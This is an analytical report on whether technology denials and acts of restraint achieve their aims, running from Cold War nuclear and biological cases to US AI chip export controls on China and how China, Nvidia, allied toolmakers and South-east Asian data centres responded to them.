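It is harder to tell how much of the fall the new rules caused. The late 1990s were unusually good for American firms, which had large orders for networks of telephone satellites. Demand then collapsed after the telecoms crash, and European companies were improving regardless of the rules. Suppose that the American share fell from 65% to 45%, and would have fallen to 55% without the rules. The rules would then have caused 10 points of the fall, half of what a before-and-after comparison suggests. Companies had a reason to blame the rules for all 20 points, while supporters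 of the rules had a reason to blame the market.

In 2013 the State Department penalised Aeroflex, an American electronics company, for exporting controlled parts without licences. Some of the parts had gone into the European substitute, the supposedly ITAR-free satellites, and Thales Alenia Space dropped the product. By then Congress had allowed the government to move most commercial satellites back to a less strict export control list, but it had kept the ban on sending them to China.

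Meanwhile, China improved its rockets and built its own communications satellites. The rules stopped most direct American help but probably made little difference to the rockets, which had become reliable before the rules took effect.

### The cases compared

| Action | What its authors expected | What the other side did | Time | Probable baseline | What the reaction cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
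| US ends biological weapons, 1969 | An example to others | Signed a treaty, secretly expanded its programme | About 2 years | Expansion anyway | Little, but the example failed |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | A joint halt | Kept testing, offered talks | Talks within months, no halt | Same rate of testing | Almost nothing, but no joint halt |
| US nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Matching withdrawals | Promised similar steps | 8 days | Some warheads brought home | Nothing known |
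| US ends nuclear sharing, 1946 | Secrets stay American | Britain built a bomb | About 6 years | A British bomb, perhaps sooner | Most of the gain, except some delay |
| US refuses supercomputers to India, 1980s | No use in weapons design | Built parallel machines | About 3 years | Similar machines, less money | Part, and more as chips improved |
| US satellites on munitions list, 1999 | China stops learning from US firms | Europeans sold substitutes | About 6 years | Some European growth | Sales, but little of the security aim |

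The other side's existing intentions explain more of these outcomes than anything else. The Soviet government wanted better biological weapons, the US wanted to test, and Britain wanted a bomb, and each went ahead. In 1991 the US and Soviet governments both wanted fewer loose warheads. Governments that seemed to be responding to restraint or denial were often carrying on with their own plans, so a planner should find out what those plans are before estimating any reaction.

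Bidgood and Revill also find that a rival is more likely to match restraint when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation, and when the step requires a significant sacrifice and is hard to reverse. These conditions fit the contrast between 1985 and 1991. Gorbachev could have resumed testing at any time, while scrapped artillery shells cannot be put back into service. Bidgood and Revill also recommend telling the rival privately before going public. That seems to matter less, because Bush telephoned Gorbachev only hours before his speech and still got a matching promise.

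The other side made promises in both the 1972 treaty and the 1991 withdrawals, even though neither included inspections. The lack of inspections did affect whether anyone could tell that the promises had been kept. A planner can manage without inspections if the plan only needs a rival to take some immediate step that the rival also wants to take, but not if the plan relies on the rival's restraint for twenty years.

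Skilled people and access to supplies made denial easier to overcome. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, and India could buy good processors. Skill mattered less when a government funded years of catching up, as the Soviet government did for its biologists.

European satellite companies could sell to operators all over the world, so they could recover the cost of a new design without an order from the Chinese government. British bombs had no such market, and India's computer had few foreign customers, so in both cases the government had to pay. Denying a product with many commercial buyers therefore gives bystanders a reason to develop a substitute, even if the target can't.

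Time usually helped the side trying to get around a denial, as Luttwak would have predicted. Britain and the European satellite makers each took about six years, so either denial might have been enough for a planner who needed only two or three. But progress in getting around a denial can also be partly reversed, as it was when the European satellites turned out to depend on American parts.

### The problem with famous cases

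These cases are well known because something memorable happened, such as a country building its own machine after a refusal, often with a national hero involved. A country that gave up after a refusal has no reason to publicize it, and few historians will look for such cases.

Suppose there were 40 refusals, 10 of which led to a home-made replacement. If historians write about 9 of those 10 but only 3 of the other 30, then 9 of the 12 known cases, or 75%, show a replacement, although the true share is 25%. Famous cases can therefore help us learn how denial can fail, but we shouldn't use them to estimate how often it does.

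Governments also choose when to show restraint. Gorbachev stopped testing when the Soviet Union had reportedly finished its missile tests, and Bush withdrew weapons that had lost much of their use. As a result, there are few cases in which a government gave up something it badly needed, although such cases would tell us the most about a country or company that slows down while it is ahead.

CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) compares three attempts at nuclear cooperation with different results: Eisenhower's failed proposal for mutual aerial inspection, the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which worked for a while, and the successful negotiations that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison can suggest which conditions matter, but it can't show how often cooperation works, because the researchers picked the cases by their outcomes. To measure how often a strategy works,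 researchers need a list of cases compiled without regard to their outcomes, such as every export licence that a government refused in a given year.

Even a full list would depend on when it was made. In 1988, someone listing successful acts of restraint could reasonably have put Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons near the top, because the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret until Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who had worked in it, defected in 1989.

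## China's response to chip export controls

When the US refused to sell India the supercomputers it wanted, India built a substitute in about three years. The US has withheld its best AI chips from China for four years, and both governments have far more at stake than the US and India did. Analysts disagree about whether the controls have slowed China or helped create a competitor.

### The plan of October 2022

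On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips without a licence. It also restricted the machines, parts and expert help that Chinese factories would need to make such chips. The department gave military reasons, such as China's use of the chips to design weapons. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the US had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

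The reasoning was that without the chips, Chinese developers would have less computing power and build weaker models, so the American lead would last. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, treats the controls as one of two ways to widen the gap, the other being American investment.

The story made several assumptions about China:

- Its developers couldn't buy equally good chips elsewhere.
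- Its factories couldn't make them for many years without foreign machines.
- Better methods couldn't make up for the missing chips.
- Its government was already doing about as much as it could to build a chip industry, so a ban would add little to the effort.

Most of the argument since then has been about the last one. When the US loosened the rules in 2025, it also assumed that Chinese companies would go back to American chips if they could.

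### Tightening and loosening

| Date | Change in American policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chip-making machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need, and on more machines | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits | Tighter |
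| May 2025 | Trump administration drops a Biden rule on chip sales to most of the world | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the H200, a much stronger chip, for approved Chinese buyers | Looser |
| January 2026 | Formal rule replaces near-automatic refusal of the H200 with case-by-case review | Looser |
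| November 2026 | Rule against Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres | Tighter |

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of the January rule. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips bound for China, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them as they passed through the US. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. At the end of the month, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the US would tighten the controls again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

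### Home-made chips

Huawei expects to sell about $12 billion of AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). It aims to make about 750,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 950PR. Demand exceeds that number, and the chip's price has reportedly risen by about 20%.

Huawei's output is very small compared with American output. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), deliberately assumed far more production than anyone had reported, with Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would have produced only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that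 Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the US. Both organisations favour export controls, but CFR's assumption for 2026 was well above Huawei's own target.

Part of the reason is yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, produces the 950PR without the most advanced lithography machines, which Chinese companies can't buy, and gets substantially fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Yield is lowest for large chips. In the simplest model, the share that work is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. If D were 0.2, an invented figure, 45% of 4 cm² chips would work but only 20% of 8 cm² chips. Since a wafer also holds half as many of the larger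 chips, it would produce less than a quarter as many good ones.

SMIC plans to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years. Its total capacity rose by about 10% in the year to September 2026, based on figures in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. Most of that capacity makes older kinds of chip, so the total doesn't show whether the plan is on track.

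China is also limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. *After a blockbuster IPO, can China's memory chipmaker CXMT compete globally* (Ng, 2026) reports that analysts think memory is China's most realistic chance to narrow the gap in chips. China's share of the world memory chip market rose from almost nothing to 5% in five years, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, but ordinary memory is easier to make than the stacked kind. Huawei says its new 950DT chip carries 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory of its own design. On paper, that matches Nvidia's H200, launched in 2024, but the number of stacks Huawei can produce matters more.

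### Who supplies the Chinese market

Estimates of market share vary widely because they measure different things. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. He was lobbying for permission to sell more, so he had a reason to give a low number, and Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the three months to 25 October 2026. *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, reporter.gr's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley put the share of Chinese suppliers at under 50% in 2025 and forecast 86% by 2030. Shares of sales inside China also exclude Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

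People also often cite the collapse of China's share of Nvidia's revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) gives the share and the dollar amounts.

| Year | Nvidia's sales to China, including Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2022 | $5.8 billion | 21.5% |
| 2023 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2024 | $17.1 billion | 13% |
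| 2025 (nine months) | $11.3 billion | 7.6% |

Nvidia's sales to China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, even as export controls steadily tightened. China's share of Nvidia's total sales fell because sales to the rest of the world grew even faster, so substitution by Chinese buyers can't explain most of the fall up to 2024.

### Using chips and training on them

Developers need chips to train a model and then to run it for users, which is called inference. Chinese chips work well for inference but poorly for training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer, optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips before releasing it in April 2026. It gave early access to Huawei for this work, but not to Nvidia or AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor.

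Training is moving more slowly. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei claimed to have done the post-training of a DeepSeek model on 1,000 Ascend chips. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, usually takes much less computing power than pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of words. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) notes that the claim came from the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city.

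Software has been as much of an obstacle as hardware, because most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform. In September, DeepSeek and Huawei released free programming tools for Ascend chips, and Huawei expected its new systems to be used more widely for training in 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *China's DeepSeek Teams Up With Huawei To Advance Ascend Chip Infra*. Huawei has also brought its next training chip forward from the third quarter of 2027 to the first.

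### More efficient models

Early in 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 even though DeepSeek had used weaker chips. DeepSeek's engineers had found ways around the slow connections between Nvidia's H800 chips. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* treats R1 as proof that the controls were self-defeating because they pushed Chinese developers towards cleverer methods.

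Chip scarcity gave DeepSeek a reason to economise, but developers everywhere try to cut the cost of training, so they would have made many efficiency gains even without the controls. DeepSeek could also buy H800s legally at first, because Nvidia had designed them to fit the 2022 limits. R1 is therefore weak evidence about what developers can do without good American chips.

Efficiency gains also spread to rivals. If a new method cuts the computation needed for a given model to a third, a country with 80 units of computing power can do what used to take 240. A country with 800 units that learns the method can do what used to take 2,400, so it keeps its ten-to-one advantage. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers do learn them. James Sanders, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, expects China to remain a fast follower because any given level of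 capability costs less to reach over time, while the frontier costs more.

How much efficiency gains weaken the controls depends on what the controls are meant to achieve. Methods that both sides share do little harm if the US wants to stay ahead, but they can make the controls fail if it wants to keep China from ever reaching some dangerous capability, because the computing power needed to reach it keeps falling.

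### Distillation

Chip export controls don't cover distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A Chinese developer can send many questions to an American model and train its own model to imitate the replies, which saves much of the computation and research behind those replies.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays reporting by The Information that Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation far more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers said the companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could grow to nine months without any distillation.

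On that estimate, distillation gains Chinese developers three to six months. The figure comes secondhand from a leaked discussion, but the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate to one another. The chip controls did not necessarily cause the distillation. Copying a better model saves compute, which would tempt developers however many chips they had, though a shortage makes the saving more valuable.

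If the gap between American and Chinese AI models widens in 2027, the cause will be hard to identify. Within three months, American developers acted against distillation, the US restricted the use of overseas data centres, and Nvidia stopped its licensed sales. Comparing models from before and after these changes won't separate their effects.

### Refusing American chips

After the US allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the third quarter. When Trump allowed the H200, Chinese regulators met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they needed, and considered letting companies import them only if they also bought Chinese chips (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). In January 2026 customs officers received instructions to block the H200, according to *Two Can Play at That Game*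 (Jordamøn, 2026). Shanghai and some other cities were already requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic makers.

Despite the Chinese government's block on H200 imports, several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 of the chips later in the year. But by November about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. According to one estimate in Chinese media, Huawei's Ascend 950 is roughly equal to an H200 for training. If that is right, the government was holding back computing power equal to about 80% of Huawei's 2026 production target for its main chip.

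In the short run, this reaction adds to the effect of the American controls because it leaves Chinese developers with even fewer chips, so this part of the offset ratio is negative. But in the long run, it gives Huawei guaranteed customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia. The American officials who loosened the rules hoped to slow China's drive for independence by allowing sales of slightly older chips, which could only work if the Chinese government let companies buy them.

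### Retaliation

China has answered with export controls of its own, mostly on metals:

- In July 2023 it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, which chip makers use, would need licences.
- In December 2024, a day after the US restricted high-bandwidth memory, it banned exports of both metals to the US, along with antimony.
- In April 2025 it required licences for seven rare earth metals, this time in answer to American tariffs.
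- In October 2025 it extended the rare earth controls to foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, a technique it copied from the American chip rules.

China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chip makers use, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026). After the November 2026 rules, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but didn't name any, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

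Retaliation gives Chinese developers no extra computing power, so it doesn't appear in an offset ratio that counts chips. Instead, it reduces the American government's willingness to keep the controls. The clearest example came after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October 2025. China suspended its newest rare earth controls for a year, and the US did the same with a September rule that had extended its trade blacklists to subsidiaries of companies already on them. The meeting also covered tariffs and farm exports, so rare earths were not the only reason for the US suspension.

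### The case that the controls backfired

Daniel Castro, who heads a Washington think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), makes the argument in Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*. Five years earlier, Chinese AI companies overwhelmingly used American technology. Once they saw that a new rule could cut them off, they began to pay for alternatives they could control. Their money and feedback helped Huawei improve its chips, and software writers followed the customers. Castro grants that the controls delayed projects and forced companies to use worse chips, but expects a stronger competitor in the end. (ITIF's supporters include corporations.)

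The strongest part of this argument is that the controls made private Chinese companies buy domestic chips. The Chinese government had money for chip makers long before 2022, but it could not easily make those companies choose a worse chip with unfamiliar software.

Weaker evidence comes from ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), which points out that TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend chip in 2019, that American restrictions drove production to mainland China, and that Huawei was producing an improved version there by 2022. But those restrictions targeted Huawei itself and came in 2019 and 2020. The example shows that restrictions can move production, but the October 2022 controls came too late to have caused this move.

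*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a September 2026 report on chokepoints, the products for which China depends on foreign suppliers. The report concluded that Chinese companies had benefited from the American restrictions. How much they benefited depends on how they would have done without them. For instance, Chinese regulators were speeding up stock market reviews and reforming listing rules in ways that favour technology companies (Deloitte, *1H 2026 review and outlook of the Chinese mainland and Hong Kong*, 2026), so some suppliers would have found it easier to raise money even without the restrictions.

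Share prices are a slightly better test because investors react within days. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that shares in Chinese companies that supply AI chip makers rose sharply after the rules of November 2026. Investors evidently expected the rules to bring these companies more business. That supports Castro's point about customers, but a company can profit from a shortage while the country as a whole has less computing power.

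### The case that the controls bought time

The opposing argument is that China was always going to build its own chip industry. It set up a $22 billion national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and added $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A 2015 Chinese government plan had already aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components by 2025, so the ambition predates the controls and the timetable has slipped.

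Leading Chinese developers also kept looking for Nvidia chips. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model in 2026 largely with Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models (whose internal numbers anyone can download) that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed China to buy. When the US moved against overseas data centres, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. These companies would have had little reason to seek Nvidia chips or complain about the rule if Chinese chips had been an adequate replacement.

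Export controls can delay China now and speed up its substitution of domestic chips later, as analysts expected of the November 2026 rules. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), Charles Wessner of CSIS similarly argues that controls can delay China, but that lasting American leadership needs investment at home.

### What would have happened anyway

Both cases need a baseline, and the chip funds give a crude one for the government's effort. The second fund was 32% larger than the first. Had the third grown at the same rate, it would have been about $38 billion instead of $47.5 billion, so at most about a fifth of it looks like a reaction to the 2022 controls. Even this estimate is shaky, because the second fund came a few months after the US blacklisted Huawei and may already have been partly a reaction. Counting the whole $47.5 billion as a reaction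 would be similar to a mistake Echevarria found among American officials, who took an enemy's existing habits for a response to American strength.

The baseline for the delay case is how many Nvidia chips China would have bought without export controls. Nvidia's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was about $149 billion, and the table shows how the result depends on the share China would have bought. The table counts three-quarters of Huawei's 2025 AI chip sales, about $5.6 billion, entirely as a reaction to the controls.

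| China's share of Nvidia's revenue without controls | Sales to China without controls | Sales lost | Share offset by Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26%, as in 2021 | $39 billion | $27 billion | about 20% |
| 15% | $22 billion | $11 billion | about 50% |

The lower baseline may be more realistic, since American cloud companies have increased their spending enormously and China's share would probably have shrunk anyway. The estimate includes some chips that Huawei would have sold without the controls, but leaves out other Chinese chip makers, smuggling and rented chips, so it could be too high or too low overall. Dollars are also a poor measure of computing power. But even the 50% figure is well short of a backfire, which needs more than 100%.

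Economists have estimated the causal effects of export controls more carefully, but mainly for American companies. A 2024 staff report by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value and became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some the controls didn't cover. That supports one step in Castro's argument, because even an unlisted Chinese company has reason to look for a Chinese supplier. The report doesn't measure how many more chips China made as a result.

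The most useful numbers on China come from a scenario model in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (Goujon and Reynolds, December 2026). The model compares the computing power installed in the US with the total available to Chinese companies under two policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers, and the tighter one stops remote access, smuggling and H200 sales. The table gives the American lead in 2030 under each policy.

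| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | 17 times | 5 times |

In either column, tighter controls leave China much further behind. But this assumes that American policy doesn't affect how quickly Chinese production grows, which Castro disputes. If he is entirely right, and tighter controls turn slow growth into quick growth, the comparison is between the top left and bottom right of the table, and the US lead is 5 times in both. China's reaction would cancel the whole effect of tighter controls by 2030, but not reverse it. The US would still gain before then, because its lead in 2027 is 12 times under the tighter policy and 7 times under the looser one.

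In this model, the tighter policy does at least as well as the looser one up to 2030, even on Castro's assumption. The result depends on what speed counts as "quickly". The model also stops while the Chinese factories are presumably still expanding, so it can't show whether the lead would last.

### What DeepSeek's next model could settle

STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported on 3 November 2026 that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the report to industry sources, and DeepSeek may yet change the plan. According to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026), training would take place in 2027, with the Ascend 950 as the core hardware. V5 would be DeepSeek's first major model pre-trained on Ascend.

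Pre-training is the harder test because tens of thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks, and a fault in a few can interrupt the rest. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train an earlier model on Huawei's chips, then gone back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, now calls training on domestic chips one of the company's biggest strategic bets and says it must succeed, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026).

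A successful training run would show that Huawei's chips and software can do the most demanding job in AI, but not that China has enough of them. By the Chinese media estimate, training a model with two trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) takes about 30,000 Ascend 950 chips. That is 4% of the 750,000 that Huawei hopes to make in 2026, so supply needn't prevent a single run. But developers also need chips to run experiments and serve hundreds of millions of users, and a shortage would affect that work.

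DeepSeek's account may not be enough to establish how V5 was trained, because the company could do most of the training on Nvidia chips and only the last stage on Huawei's. Outsiders should look for the number of chips, the length of the run and any earlier failed attempts. If DeepSeek publishes V5's weights, as it has done with other models, researchers could also check them for the kind of patterns that pointed to Blackwell.

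Training V5 successfully on Chinese chips wouldn't settle whether the controls backfired, because DeepSeek might have backed a domestic supplier anyway. The US restriction on overseas data centres, at least, can't have prompted the plan, which was reported two weeks earlier. If the training succeeds in 2027, Chinese chips will have taken about five years from the first controls to reach this stage, close to the six Britain needed to build its atomic bomb. If DeepSeek has to go back to Nvidia again, the delay will be longer.

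## How third countries and companies responded to chip export controls

The October 2022 controls targeted China but also changed what other companies and governments could earn. Chip designers stood to lose a large market. Foreign toolmakers could win orders that American ones had to refuse, and data centre owners in South-east Asia gained new tenants.

### Nvidia designs around the limits

Nvidia, an American company, reacted the quickest. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. About a month later, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its A100 but exchanged data at only 400. It then made the H800 by slowing the newer H100's data exchange in the same way, and DeepSeek's engineers learned to work around the H800's slow connections.

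In October 2023 the US Commerce Department replaced connection speed with "performance density" in its chip export controls, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Regulators were already using total processing performance (TPP), which is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it makes it harder to get round the rule by selling several small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia responded to the new rule with the H20 chip.

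| | Limit for a chip of this kind | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,400 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 3.2 | 2.9 | 19.4 |

Neither limit covered memory. Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and made that memory faster to read, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users. Officials had foreseen something of the kind and required exporters to notify the government before shipping chips in what Mondaq describes as a "gray zone" just under the thresholds. Even so, the H20 stayed on sale without a licence until April 2025. Nvidia then wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

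Nvidia also tried to change the rules. It opposed the Biden administration's "AI Diffusion Rule", which would have limited chip sales to most of the world, and a bill that would have made chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Congress left that bill out of its defence legislation in December 2025. Trump's officials came to accept Nvidia's argument that Chinese developers would otherwise build on Huawei's chips. But they also wanted a share of the revenue and a truce over rare earths, so it is unclear how much the lobbying influenced them.

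### Allied toolmakers sell before the deadline

The US alone can't cut China off from chip-making machines. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates the market for advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies supply many of the other machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to join the controls, but not immediately. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch controls in September, but ASML could still ship some of the covered machines until the end of the year.

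Chinese chip makers used the interval to buy chip-making machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 46% in the third quarter of 2023. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders because other customers had postponed theirs. If so, some of the rise was not a reaction to the controls.

South Korea's government passed no matching controls and instead bargained on behalf of its companies. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China, and the US let them keep importing American machines, first for a year and then indefinitely. In 2025 the US announced that it would withdraw the indefinite permission, but later settled on yearly approvals. Samsung also kept selling high-bandwidth memory to China until the US restricted it in December 2024. Reuters reported that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024,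 as Huawei and others stockpiled it.

The December 2024 rules also restricted other countries' exports. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, they cover foreign-made chip tools that contain any American-designed chip, and exporters have to presume that all tools do. The US exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea. Governments that had adopted controls therefore kept more say over their exporters.

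### What the controls did to trade

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried to separate the effect of the controls from other influences on the chip trade. They used monthly exports of 32 kinds of chip, wafer and chip-making equipment from the US, the EU, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. They matched these exports with four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023, leaving out restrictions on named companies such as Huawei.

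The method is a triple difference. Suppose that after a new control, European exports of the covered machines to China grow by 80%, exports of uncovered chip products to China grow by 20%, and exports of both kinds to other countries grow by 10%. China's general increase in chip-related purchases accounts for a factor of 1.2. Covered and uncovered exports grew equally elsewhere, so no further adjustment is needed. The method therefore attributes a factor of 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5, or a 50% increase, to the control.

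| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the controls |
|---|---|
| US chips | −22% |
| US equipment | No clear effect |
| Chips from the other six exporters | No clear effect on average |
| Equipment from the other six exporters | +66% |
| EU equipment | +139% |
| Singaporean equipment | +94% |
| Japanese equipment | +65% |
| Taiwanese equipment | −38% |
| Taiwanese chips | −26% |

The 66% increase is worth about $11.5 billion a year. It built up only after about eight months, and it was larger after the November 2023 controls (74%) than after the October 2022 controls (28%). Bonnet and colleagues think that Chinese companies were buying ahead of further restrictions. Taiwan instead added to the controls' effect, probably because its chip industry depends heavily on American customers.

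The estimated fall in American chip exports is only just distinguishable from zero, and the rise in equipment exports could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. The baseline is a more serious source of doubt, because China's chip funds were paying for new factories at the same time, and factories need the machines that the controls covered. Bonnet and colleagues can't fully remove this influence without also removing the effect they want to measure. When they adjust for it more broadly, the estimated rise in equipment exports falls to about 37%.

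American equipment exports didn't clearly fall either, so much of the extra European and Japanese equipment probably added to American machines rather than replacing them. In dollars, China ended up with more equipment than before. But the trade categories don't separate the most advanced machines, which the controls targeted, from older ones. ASML, for instance, reportedly sold Chinese customers more of the older models it could still export.

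### What American suppliers lost

The New York Fed's 2024 study, an early result, examined restrictions on particular Chinese customers, which Bonnet and colleagues left out. It found that affected American suppliers, besides losing market value, borrowed less from banks, earned less and employed fewer people. It found no sign that they replaced their Chinese customers with ones in America or friendly countries.

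Later research has mostly supported the 2024 study. According to Bonnet and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Crosignani, a co-author of that study, and his colleagues has similar results for suppliers but also finds that the Chinese companies reorganised their supply chains. Another study they cite found that targeted Chinese companies that had relied on American imports became more innovative, while their American suppliers became less so.

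This is consistent with steady American equipment exports, since one supplier can lose a customer while others sell more to the rest of China. The $130 billion also measures what investors feared when the restrictions came out, not the sales the companies later lost.

### Renting out chips in South-east Asia

An operator in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, might import servers and rent out their chips to a Chinese developer, which runs its programs on them remotely. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

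Data centre operators had reason to think that renting out computing capacity was legal. The Commerce Department had advised that this fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that Malaysian law didn't control AI servers and that data centres could lease to anyone they liked, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026).

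Latiff and Kok report in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump* that Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The US was the largest foreign investor, followed by China and Singapore, so the government had good reason not to choose between the US and China.

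The controls caused only some of the data centre construction in Johor, Malaysia. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, so builders moved across the border before the first chip rule. American cloud companies also wanted capacity in Johor.

### Estimates of smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of chips had arrived in the three months after the US restricted the H20, based on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals.

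The newspaper's figure is a minimum because it counts only what reporters could trace. If we guess that a chip and its share of a server cost about $60,000, $1 billion would buy some 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year at that rate. The think tank's range is very wide because its estimate also includes deals that nobody had found. Both estimates are consistent with smuggling mattering little or a great deal.

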